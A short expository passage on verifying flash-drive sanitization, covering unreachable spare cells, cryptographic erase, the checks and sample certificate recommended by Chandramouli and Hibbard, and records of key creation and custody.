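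The operator mostly has to trust the manufacturer that a flash drive has been erased, because ordinary read commands can't reach the spare cells and destroying a key leaves the ciphertext unchanged. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend checking that the erase command completed without errors and that the drive is healthy, and they provide a sample certificate for recording the result. If a key was erased, the useful evidence is a record of where it was created, who held copies, and when the drive first received encrypted data.
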